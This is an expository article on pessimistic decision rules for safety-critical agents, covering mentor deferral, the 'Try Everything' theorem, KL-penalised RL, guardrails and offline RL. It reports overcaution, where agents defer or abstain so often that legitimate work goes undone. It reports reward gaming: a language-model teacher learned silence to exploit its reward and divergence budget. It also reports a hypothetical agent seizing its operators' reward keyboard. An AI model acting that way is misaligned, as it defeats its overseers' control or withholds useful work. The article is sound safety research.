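# Pessimism as a safety principle for driverless cars, care robots and other agents in safety-critical work

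## Why unfamiliar situations are dangerous for an agent at work

In the study of artificial agents, pessimism is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. For each option, the agent considers the worst outcome that is plausible given its evidence, then picks the option whose worst outcome is best. An agent here is any system that repeatedly acts on its surroundings based on what it observes, such as a driverless car or a surgical robot. Game theory has a closely related rule, which is to play the move that does best against the opponent's strongest reply. AI safety researchers have adopted pessimism because agents increasingly work where one mistake can injure someone, and because the rule tends to keep agents away from actions whose effects nobody has seen. The drawback is that an agent that avoids untried actions also misses any benefits they would have brought. People disagree about whether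 avoiding the risk is worth that loss, and for which machines.

### Two imagined cases

A driverless car is carrying a passenger home at dusk. A water main has burst, and someone has closed the street with a parked van and a plastic barrier. There is no sign, and the closure is not on the car's map. The car could drive through the gap beside the van, mount the pavement, reverse, or stay where it is.

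A care robot helps an elderly woman from her bed to her chair every morning. One evening she slides from the chair to the floor and asks the robot to lift her. It has lifted her hundreds of times, but always from a sitting position. She may be unhurt, or she may have a broken hip that a lift would make worse, and the robot can't tell which from its sensor data.

Each machine runs a policy, a rule for choosing its next action. Engineers often produce a policy by reinforcement learning. The agent takes actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The car might gain a point for each finished trip, lose a fraction of a point for hard braking, and lose many points for a collision.

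An agent may also have world-models, which are hypotheses that predict what it will observe and what reward it will get after each action. One world-model might predict that the gap beside the van leads to an empty street, and another that it leads to a trench with people working in it. Both fit every trip the car has made, because it has never driven past a barrier. The car's uncertainty between them is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more experience could remove it. Watching more coin tosses, by contrast, would not reduce the uncertainty about the next one.

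Engineers can measure signs of epistemic uncertainty. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) used an ensemble, a group of models that all learn the same task, on a slot machine with two arms. The training data contained pulls of the first arm only. The models agreed closely about the first arm and disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second.

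The closed street and the woman on the floor are unfamiliar situations, unlike anything in the agent's training or experience. The gap between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift, and it does real damage. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Plaut also argues that more training will never close the gap entirely, because no training set covers everything and new kinds of situations keep arising after training ends.

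Training data can also leave unclear what the agent should do. In Plaut's example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop now finds a vase there. Its training is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Similarly, the care robot's record of successful lifts supports "lift her whenever she asks" just as well as "lift her when she is sitting up".

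### Trial and error when some mistakes are final

An agent that learns from reward has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict, because one of them might be better than the actions it already uses. In a video game this does no lasting harm, since the level restarts. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that exploration methods with strong guarantees tend to make a similar assumption, called ergodicity, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Such methods can favour whatever states the agent has visited least. They noted that most physical systems would break long before this exploration was finished.

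More than a decade later, the assumption that an agent can recover from its errors is still common in the field. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of it. Some proofs assume that the agent is periodically returned to its starting point. Others assume that it can always reach every state, or require only that it do as well as possible from wherever its past errors have left it. None of these approaches suits a driverless car, because no amount of good driving afterwards can make up for a fatal crash. Plaut prefers to call such errors "irreparable" rather than "irreversible", because some irreversible errors do little harm, such as breaking a plate that can be replaced.

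When harm is irreparable, an agent can choose badly even if it knows the odds. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less one point for every time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone has a 1% chance of destroying the robot on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually and then earn nothing. On these figures, the safe route has the higher expected total from about the 23rd trip. The per-trip average is misleading because it leaves out the future rewards lost when the robot is destroyed.

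A world-model can hide the same danger. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) examines planners that score each plan by a single predicted future. Standard training pushes that prediction towards the mean of the possible futures. For an agent about to cross thin ice, the mean of "gets across" and "falls through" is a state somewhere between the two, in which the agent doesn't fall. In the paper's worked example, the direct path across the ice takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls in and loses the whole episode of 50 steps. The true expected number of steps is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30, while a detour takes 20. The planner still crosses the ice, because the future it predicts doesn't include the fall. A car with such a model would plan to drive through the gap because its prediction averages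 an empty street and a trench.

These examples at least give the odds (1% in the crowd and one half on the ice), but the car at the barrier has no such figure.

### Heaven or Hell

In the simplest version of the problem, an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and Hutter had already described a version of it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

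Suppose the agent will live for 1,000 steps. It would collect 1,000 if it knew which action was which. But the two possible worlds look identical until it acts, and whichever action its policy picks first yields 0 in one of them. Tossing a coin gives 500 on average and still leaves the agent in Hell half the time. Learning theorists measure failure by regret, the shortfall from what the best policy would have earned, and count an algorithm as successful if its regret per step shrinks towards zero. Here it never shrinks. The first action reveals which world the agent is in, but too late for the agent to use the information. Extra computing power would not help either, because the agent has no evidence about which world it is in before it acts.

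So every guarantee about learning has to assume that errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge of what is dangerous, or that it has someone to ask. The rival approaches to unfamiliar situations differ largely in which of these they assume.

The puzzle is harsher than most real choices in two respects. Its prizes are symmetrical, whereas driving through the gap could save a few minutes at best and kill someone at worst. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models this asymmetry by capping the reward for acting while leaving the losses unlimited. The car can also stop, an option the puzzle leaves out. Both differences favour caution at the barrier, but they help the care robot much less, because the woman is on a hard floor and leaving her there also does harm.

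Hutter responded to the puzzle by changing how agents are scored. He argued that an agent that picks Hell because it lacks information has made one wrong decision and should be judged for only that one, however many rewards it loses as a result. Under this scoring, an agent does well if its wrong decisions become rare. Plaut and colleagues object to this forgiving standard, which is called asymptotic optimality.

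### What an agent must try in order to become optimal everywhere

An agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense if, whatever environment it is in, the value of its policy (the discounted reward it can expect from now on) converges with probability 1 to the best value attainable from its present position. This standard sounds undemanding, because an agent that falls into a trap can still meet it if it then acts as well as the trap allows. An agent meets the weaker form if its average shortfall from the best value shrinks to zero over time. Leike and Hutter (2015) pointed out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent can do this by walking into an inescapable trap where the best policy is simple.

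Even this turns out to be ruinous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent with the guarantee will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. They assume the following:

- The agent must become optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an environment may depend on the entire history of what the agent has done and seen.
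- The environment never restarts.
- The true environment satisfies a "No Heaven" condition: no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever.

The central lemma in the proof is called "Try Everything". According to this lemma, in any recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up, the agent must carry out each behaviour that a computer program could specify, infinitely often and for as many steps as one likes.

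Suppose the car has driven at speed through a gap in a barrier 40 times, with poor results, and never does so again. A second world could be identical to this one until the 41st such drive, after which reward is at its maximum forever. The car's records fit both worlds equally well, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it therefore permanently forgoes the maximum reward and never becomes optimal. This breaks the guarantee, which covers every computable world, including the second one. To keep the guarantee, the car must make the 41st drive, and the same reasoning then applies to the 42nd. The argument needs the No Heaven condition because a car already earning near-maximal reward would lose almost nothing by never making the drive.

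If a course of action, started from a situation that keeps recurring, has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, say 1%, then by the lemma the agent keeps taking that course indefinitely. Its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. The theorem covers any event, desirable or not. The event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recurring opportunity remains to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

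Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" when its own destruction has become inaccessible to it, though such an agent might seem perfectly safe. They reason that anything able to act in the physical world can ordinarily wreck itself, so an agent that no longer can must have lost most of its powers. They grant that this does not hold for a chess program, and that an event might become inaccessible for some esoteric reason that has little to do with incapacity. This half of the theorem's name therefore rests more on interpretation than on proof.

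In a small simulation, three asymptotically optimal agents were placed in a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. All three agents explored until they fell into a trap. Another agent left exploration to a mentor, who avoided the known traps and otherwise moved at random, and it did better than all three.

The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and nobody builds cars to be optimal in every computable world. The argument does not apply if the designer is willing to rule out worlds in which the 41st crash leads to high reward forever, or if the agent weighs such worlds by their probability. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that weighs worlds this way. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 thereafter, or else 0 forever.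 At the start, trying the second action once has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first, so the agent should try it. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the expected benefit of trying again is less than the reward it would give up. The agent then reasonably stops exploring, but it has no assurance that it has found the best policy.

The theorem forces that choice. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An agent has to leave some such questions unanswered if it is to survive in a dangerous world, and its designers have to decide which.

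### Provoked and presented novelty

The agents in the theorem reach the edge of the trap by trying things. An unfamiliar situation that the agent's own action causes is provoked novelty. Other unfamiliar situations, such as the burst water main and the woman's fall, arise whatever the agent does. Even then, the agent's next move could add provoked novelty, if the car drives past the barrier or the robot lifts the woman from a position it has never lifted from before.

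Pessimism directly addresses novelty that an agent's own actions provoke. If an action has no precedent, the evidence leaves terrible outcomes plausible, so a pessimistic agent prefers something it has better grounds to trust. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an event as a set of histories that each end in an action. The event happens when the agent's latest action completes one of those histories. The paper's safety theorem likewise concerns the agent's part in causing such an event for the first time. If every available action would cause the event, the proof relies on the agent handing the choice to its mentor.

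Unfamiliar situations that the world presents to the agent are harder to handle, because declining to act may not be safe. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far enough from the familiar, no algorithm can both explore safely and learn when acting would be beneficial, so the agent's best course is to abstain every time. In their model, abstaining always earns a reward of exactly zero, but a car that stops in fast traffic or a robot that does nothing for an injured woman could cause harm. A pessimistic agent still ranks its options in these cases by comparing how badly each might turn out, but the ranking can be no better than the world-models behind it.

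There are three competing views on what an agent should do in an unfamiliar situation. The first is to assume the worst, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does, and take the action whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. The second, which Plaut defends, is to detect that the situation is unfamiliar and then either hand the choice to a mentor (a person or trusted policy) or stop and switch to a fallback (an action or policy prepared in advance). The third is to learn from the unfamiliar situation, as Ni and colleagues' agent does when it tries the slot machine's untried arm a few times and then settles on whichever arm pays better.

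## The case for assuming the worst

Researchers were designing worst-case planners a quarter-century before Cohen and Hutter proposed their pessimistic agent. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that expected value can mislead and proposed ranking policies by their worst possible result. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce one of the examples, in which policy A averages 311 points but can earn as little as 44, while policy B always earns 310. A planner that maximizes the average picks A to gain one point, while a worst-case planner picks B.

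Heger's learning algorithm, which is built on this idea, estimates the value of each action and only ever revises that estimate downwards. A single unlucky result therefore counts against an action permanently, however rare it was. Gaskett later tested the algorithm on a simulated walk near a cliff, where moves had partly random results, and found that this extreme pessimism did more harm than good. One likely reason is that if chance could ruin any route, every route has the same worst case, so the agent has no grounds for preferring a wide path to a narrow ledge.

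Work on robust Markov decision processes took a different cautious approach. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, with a fixed probability for each transition. A robust planner knows these probabilities only to within a margin of error, and picks the policy that does best under the worst probabilities within that margin. Cohen and Hutter object that the planner must then have a rough idea of the probability of every transition, including those into failure. An agent could get that idea only by visiting the states it is supposed to avoid.

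The pessimistic agent assumes the worst only about which world-model is correct. Within each model, it averages over the possible outcomes in the usual way, so it will accept a known 1% risk of arriving late.

### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world-models, possibly infinite, and gives them prior weights that sum to 1. The models' predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far, and no situation has to recur. After each step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights. This is Bayes' rule, and the updated weights are the posterior, the agent's current beliefs about which world it is in.

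Next the agent ranks the models by weight and selects them from the top down until they account for more than a fraction β of its belief. It ignores the rest. The value of β, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of pessimism. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

The agent then calculates each policy's value, from 0 to 1, in every model it has kept. A policy's pessimistic value is the lowest of these values, and the agent follows the policy whose pessimistic value is highest. Sunehag and Hutter had earlier designed an optimistic agent that used the highest value instead, because optimism encourages exploration. Using the lowest value discourages the agent from trying new things.

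Take the car at the barrier, and let E be the event that it drives past a barrier. Suppose the car gives a weight of 0.80 to a model in which E is harmless, gives 0.12 to a model in which E brings zero reward forever, and spreads the other 0.08 thinly over many models. Driving through the gap has a value of 0.9 if E is harmless, and reversing has a value of 0.7 in both main models.

- At β = 0.75, the harmless model is enough on its own, since 0.80 exceeds 0.75. The car compares 0.9 with 0.7 and drives through.
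- At β = 0.90, the car has to add the second model, which brings the total to 0.92. Driving through now has a pessimistic value of 0, and the car reverses.

A car that weighted the two models by probability would score driving through the gap at 0.72 and reversing at about 0.64, so it would drive through despite a 12% chance of disaster.

The agent also has to decide when to defer to its mentor, letting the mentor choose the action. It keeps a separate set of beliefs about how the mentor behaves and updates them whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The agent defers if the result exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. If the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, an apparent advantage of 0.4 for the mentor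 gives a 20% chance of deferring. The agent also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero, which means that every policy available to it has zero value in at least one model it takes seriously.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety result is the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Take any event E that has not happened yet. With high probability, the agent will never in its lifetime be the one to make E happen for the first time. Either the mentor takes the action that does so, or E never happens. The probability of this is at least

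1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

where μ is the true world-model, w(μ) is its prior weight, and c_E is a number that shrinks as E gets harder to describe.

The proof uses an imaginary twin of the real world that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's list contains every world-model that a program could run within some limit on time and memory. The twin is on the list if a program could also check, within a related limit, whether the latest action has caused E. The number c_E is the twin's prior weight divided by the true model's.

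Until E happens, the twin and the real world predict the same observations and rewards, so no evidence can favor one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. The car could drive for ten years without weakening the hypothesis that its first trip past a barrier will end all reward.

The twin deters the agent for as long as it is among the models the agent has kept. The ignored models together hold less than 1 − β of the agent's belief, so any model with more weight than that must be in the kept set. The twin is therefore kept as long as the true model's weight stays above (1 − β)/c_E. Unlucky observations can lower that weight by favouring a wrong model, but a steep fall is improbable. The inverse of the true model's weight behaves like a share price in a fair market, where nobody can expect to profit by holding the share. If the price had a better than one-in-ten chance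 of ever rising tenfold, an investor could expect to profit by waiting for that rise and selling. So the true model's weight has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value, w(μ), and the same rule holds for any other fraction. A fall to (1 − β)/c_E is a fall to (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)) of the starting value, so the chance that the twin is ever dropped is at most that fraction.

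While the twin is in the set, any policy that is about to cause E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers a policy with a positive value if there is one. Otherwise, the mentor chooses.

Suppose the true model starts with half of the agent's belief, so w(μ) = 0.5, and c_E is 0.01. To keep the chance of failure to 5%, 1 − β can be at most 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00025. So β must be at least 0.99975, and the agent may ignore only one part in 4,000 of its belief. The same 5% limit covers all events with a c_E of 0.01 or more together, because the argument fails only if the true model's weight collapses. As long as that weight stays high enough, the twins for all these events remain in the set.

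These inputs are generous, however. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor-led practice could make w(μ) quite large before the agent takes over. That practice doesn't raise c_E, because the twin fits it equally well. Under a common theoretical prior, which halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, a c_E of 0.01 means that E must be described in fewer than seven bits. Describing "a pedestrian gets hurt" may well take more than 100 bits, and even 100 would require 1 − β to be about 2 × 10⁻³².

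A lower β may be enough for some dangers, because ordinary hypotheses can serve the same purpose as the twin. When Cohen introduced the work on the AI Alignment Forum in February 2020, he imagined an agent in Oxford whose operators type in its reward at a keyboard. One world-model predicts reward from the operators' satisfaction, and another predicts it from the keys pressed. An agent that gave enough weight to the second would expect to gain by seizing the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would take account of the first, which predicts that seizing the keyboard would displease the operators and earn little reward. Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is informal, and that the reassuring part, about the pessimistic agent, needs more rigour than the worrying part.

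The theorem is attractive because nobody has to define the harm. A designer who wants the care robot never to break a hip needs only an upper limit on how much computation it would take to recognise that event. For the same reason, the theorem does not distinguish good events from bad ones. The first trip through a new tunnel is also unprecedented, so it too has a twin, a model that predicts zero reward after the trip. The mentor can remove this obstacle by driving through the tunnel. Reward then continues, contrary to the twin's prediction, and the twin's weight drops to zero. This works only if the real reward is never zero, so Cohen and Hutter assume that it always stays above some small positive amount.

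### What the agent learns from its mentor

The mentor in this design acts when asked, and its actions supply experience that a pessimistic agent would never gather alone. It does not supervise, so it never has to notice that the agent is heading for trouble. Cohen and Hutter count this as an advantage, because a person whose own actions would never lead to disaster might still fail to recognise the steps that lead to one.

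In the long run, with probability 1, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Any world-model that keeps a share of the agent's belief forever must come to agree with the truth about the effects of what the agent and the mentor actually do. The agent's worst-case estimate of the mentor's policy therefore approaches that policy's true value. Because the agent picks the policy with the best worst case, it ends up with at least that much value. As long as the mentor still seems to have an advantage, the agent keeps a real chance of deferring, which provides the missing evidence.

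Neither result includes a time by which it will hold. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in worlds this general, and Heaven-or-Hell traps rule out bounds on regret. So a manufacturer can't use the theory to work out how many years its cars would need a human on call. The requests for help may never stop entirely, even though their probability tends to zero.

The agent can also outdo its mentor. Suppose the action "heads" earns 1, the action "tails" earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, for an average of 3/4. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

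This example shows that an agent does not become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. Let E be the moment when someone watching the choices becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased. E would probably never happen if the mentor worked alone, but it happens with probability 1 when the agent is also at work. The precedent theorem still applies, so if β is high enough, the final step will usually be one of the mentor's own tosses, made after the agent's choices have brought the tally close to the 99% threshold. An outcome that a careful person would almost never bring about alone can become certain once the person shares the work with the agent, even if the agent rarely takes the last step.

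### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem requires the agent's list of world-models to include the true one and give it some positive weight. This is a weak assumption in theory, because the list can contain every world-model that a computer could run. But a real driverless car has a few neural networks instead of such a list. If none of them can represent a trench behind a barrier, the car can't account for the trench, however pessimistic it is.

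Nobody can run the agent exactly, either. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm that goes through every possible future up to a horizon. If a reward one step later counts for 1% less and the algorithm may be off by up to 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. With only ten possible combinations of action, observation and reward at each step, there are 10⁴⁵⁹ possible futures.

The mentor may cause E. If a remote operator once steers a car around a barrier and nothing goes wrong, that sets a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the car driving around a different barrier with a different hole behind it. How much this matters depends on how broadly E is defined, since "drives past a barrier into a trench" would still be unprecedented.

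Delayed harm is harder to cover. The theorem concerns the action that completes E, but a care robot might leave a walking frame out of reach at noon, and the person who needs it might fall at three. Cohen notes that "takes an action that will eventually cause E with at least a certain probability" is an event too, so the theorem can apply to it. But detecting such an event requires predicting the future, which takes more computation than checking whether someone has fallen. The event may therefore lie outside the class that the theorem covers, and even if it doesn't, its longer description requires a higher β.

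### Why staying close to human behaviour is not enough

It would be simpler to have the agent copy people, who seldom do catastrophic things. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator should mostly behave as its mentor would, but they favour their own agent because they hope it will perform better. Developers of language models try to get both safety and better performance by training a model to predict human text, then improving it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why the penalty gives little protection in unfamiliar situations.

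The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's behaviour would give an observer that the agent is acting and not the original. If the original would take some action once in about 22,000 cases, an agent that always takes it incurs a penalty of roughly 10 units, called nats. But the original only imitates people. Suppose people would never do X, but the original gives X a small probability because the evidence doesn't rule it out. An agent that does X exactly that often incurs no penalty, though its divergence from real human behaviour is infinite.

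The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues uses the same device as the twin world, but here it works against safety. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another in which they behave the same way until some event E and then follow a simple policy that collects nearly all the available reward. No data from before E can refute this second hypothesis, so a careful Bayesian imitator must give it some weight. Once E has happened, the agent can therefore follow that policy while diverging only modestly from the imitator. The size of the divergence depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the event and the reward, not on how sensible the people were. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events without precedent keep occurring.

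To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues had one copy of the language model Mixtral play a teacher and another play a student. They rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1, and limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and once the conversation had fallen silent, staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the original teacher better than the 20-nat version 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat version 85% of the time.

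Even with a limit of 10 nats, the agent strayed further from people than from the model of people, because human teachers surely stonewall their students in fewer than one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues concede that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The agent's silence was simple, but not because it was optimal, as the theory predicts. The experiment does support the theory's central step, that reinforcement learning settles on simple behaviours that an imitator has failed to rule out.

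Their remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives braking a probability of 0.9 and swerving 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks for help with the remaining 0.3. If the true model is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays close to the imitator must stay at least as close to the demonstrator. Requests for help become rarer with time. But the method is as intractable as the pessimistic agent, and no one has yet trained a leading language model this way.

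### Adversaries and harm bounds

Two proposals aim to make pessimism practical for real systems. When Cohen introduced the pessimistic agent, he suggested replacing the search over world-models with an adversary that looks for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts that the agent's plan will go badly. He developed this into a training procedure in *Safety cases for Pessimism*.

The agent acts in the world and records what happens. The adversary, a second learning program, then fits a world-model to the records. Its model must fit almost as well as the best one available, and designers can add a penalty for complexity. Within those limits, the adversary makes the predicted rewards as low as it can. The agent trains inside this model before it acts again. The agent becomes more pessimistic as designers allow a poorer fit, so this allowance sets the degree of pessimism, as β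 does. The adversary could give the care robot a model in which every lift from the floor injures someone, because nothing in the robot's records contradicts it.

Cohen argues that this changes the problem of unfamiliar situations, because inside the hostile model the agent can try actions that nobody has ever taken and learn that they end badly. Those actions are then no longer outside its training. For example, if the training records contain lies that earned the minimum reward, the adversary can choose a model in which every lie earns it, including lies too subtle for a person to catch. The safety argument is still an outline, and no experiment supports it yet. It also depends on the adversary finding the damaging model. If the adversary's training stalls before then, the agent practises in a model that is not pessimistic enough.

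An ensemble could also replace the list of world-models. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. Systems that learn from recorded data often just penalize actions that are rare in the data, which takes even less computation.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply pessimism to a guardrail, a separate program that can veto an agent's proposed actions. They picture a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, that member may be outvoted, but the committee can't underestimate the danger if it goes by its most alarmed member.

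Since real theories are not equally credible, the guardrail first has to choose which ones to consult. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept. In the barrier example, the model that predicts disaster has a weight of 0.12 out of a running total of 0.92, or about 13%, so the guardrail keeps it for any α up to 0.13.

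With the figures used earlier (a prior weight of 0.5 for the truth and a 5% chance of failure), α has to be below 0.025. That is a hundred times looser than the 0.00025 limit that the precedent theorem put on 1 − β, and the difference is exactly the factor c_E. The guardrail avoids this factor because its theories must already include predictions about harm, so someone has to supply data from which to learn about harm. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need such data, but its limit is stricter by that factor.

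### Whether enough pessimism leaves the agent useless

In a review for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah objected that a β high enough to make anyone confident of the agent's safety might leave it deferring to the mentor all the time. He doubted that a method with no information about human values could both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other techniques. He still thought the work was valuable, and that people underrated the point that avoiding drastic actions in new situations would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

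Cohen had already conceded much of this objection, acknowledging that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and that he did not know how useful it would be at a safe setting. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, he first replies that the agent cannot go on deferring to its mentor at the same rate forever, because the performance results hold for every β below 1. That answers the objection as stated, but an operator would still worry about an agent that defers for thirty years.

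He also proposes more training data, since the adversary can no longer claim that a course of action would be disastrous once it has turned out well. He suggests limiting pessimism to chosen questions, so that an agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie while staying neutral on far-fetched questions, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would surely make the agent more useful, but the designers would then have to name the dangers, and the theorem's main attraction was that they didn't have to. Another suggestion is to find training methods that force harmful models to be complicated, so that milder pessimism is enough.

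Cohen argues that if all of this fails, an agent that is too cautious at least fails gracefully. That is true of a car that stays in the depot, but much less true of one that stops in a fast lane.

Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful about how capable a pessimistic agent can be. They argue that a 99% pessimistic agent should still act on any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain, and they suspect that people very often overlook such patterns. This may be right at 99%, but the threshold in the worked example above was 99.975%, and it is far closer to certainty for dangers that are harder to describe, which leaves fewer patterns to exploit.

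The most direct evidence comes from a simulation by Bengio and colleagues. An agent had up to 25 turns on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average payout depended on its visible features and on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values, which the agent had to infer. A payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. Guardrails vetoed any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was too high. When α was close to 0, the pessimistic guardrail vetoed almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail seldom intervened and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

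The conditions were very favourable, since the hidden list was always one of 1,024 equally likely candidates and the computer could calculate the beliefs exactly. Even so, a 95% guarantee would have required an α below 0.00005, at the cautious end of the range. Other approaches can also be too cautious. *Safe But Not Sorry*, by Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, reports that existing methods for safe exploration often produce overly conservative policies. Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first on their list of open problems, because some simple theories will keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data comes in. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

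## Pessimism when learning from recorded data

Nobody can run Cohen and Hutter's agent exactly, but engineers have for years used a more practical form of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. There, an agent learns its policy from a fixed set of records, such as a fleet's driving logs or a hospital's patient files, rather than by trial and error. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that an agent that experiments on patients can harm them, and that a simulator is often no substitute because human bodies and minds are hard to simulate accurately. Collecting logs of normal operation avoids the risk of experimenting, since it doesn't change how anyone makes decisions.

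The drawback is that the agent can't test its guesses, and ordinary learning methods rely heavily on such tests.

### Why the best-looking action is often a fluke

Many of these methods estimate Q(s,a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each record holds a situation, an action, the reward that followed and the next situation. For each record, the methods move Q(s,a) towards that reward plus the highest Q-value of any action in the next situation.

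A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value can choose badly, because estimates for rarely recorded actions are noisy and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high by chance. Suppose one action succeeded in 70 of 100 recorded trials, while fifty others each have a true success rate of 50% but only four recorded trials. The chance that at least one of the fifty succeeded in all four trials is about 96%. If one did, a learner that picks the highest average will choose an action that fails half the time over the one that succeeded in 70% of its trials.

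An agent that learns by trial and error would discover the overestimate after a few more attempts. An offline learner never makes those attempts, and the error spreads backwards because the estimate for each situation depends on the estimate for the next one. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes results in which such errors grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the car's estimate for driving through the gap in the barrier were too high, nothing in the recorded data would correct it, and as the error spread, the car might even come to prefer streets that lead to barriers.

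### Subtracting a penalty for thin data

The pessimistic remedy is to rank actions by

Q(s,a) − Γ(s,a),

where the penalty Γ grows as the records of that action in that situation thin out. In problems small enough for counting, Che gives a penalty roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Four times as many records therefore halve it.

One way to set the penalty is Hoeffding's inequality. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the observed one. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Take two actions:

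- Action A averages 0.70 over 100 trials. The margin is 0.14, so the lower bound is about 0.56.
- Action B averages 0.90 over 4 trials. The margin is 0.68, so the lower bound is about 0.22.

The greedy learner takes B and the pessimist takes A. Even a perfect record over four trials has a lower bound of only 0.32, so the pessimist doesn't choose any of the fifty flukes either. B would need to average 0.90 over 17 trials to overtake A.

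B may well be the better action, but the pessimistic offline learner can't run the 13 missing trials itself and has to wait for someone to gather more data. Cohen and Hutter's agent could get that data by watching its mentor. Both agents accept known risks, so A's penalty covers only what the learner doesn't know about A.

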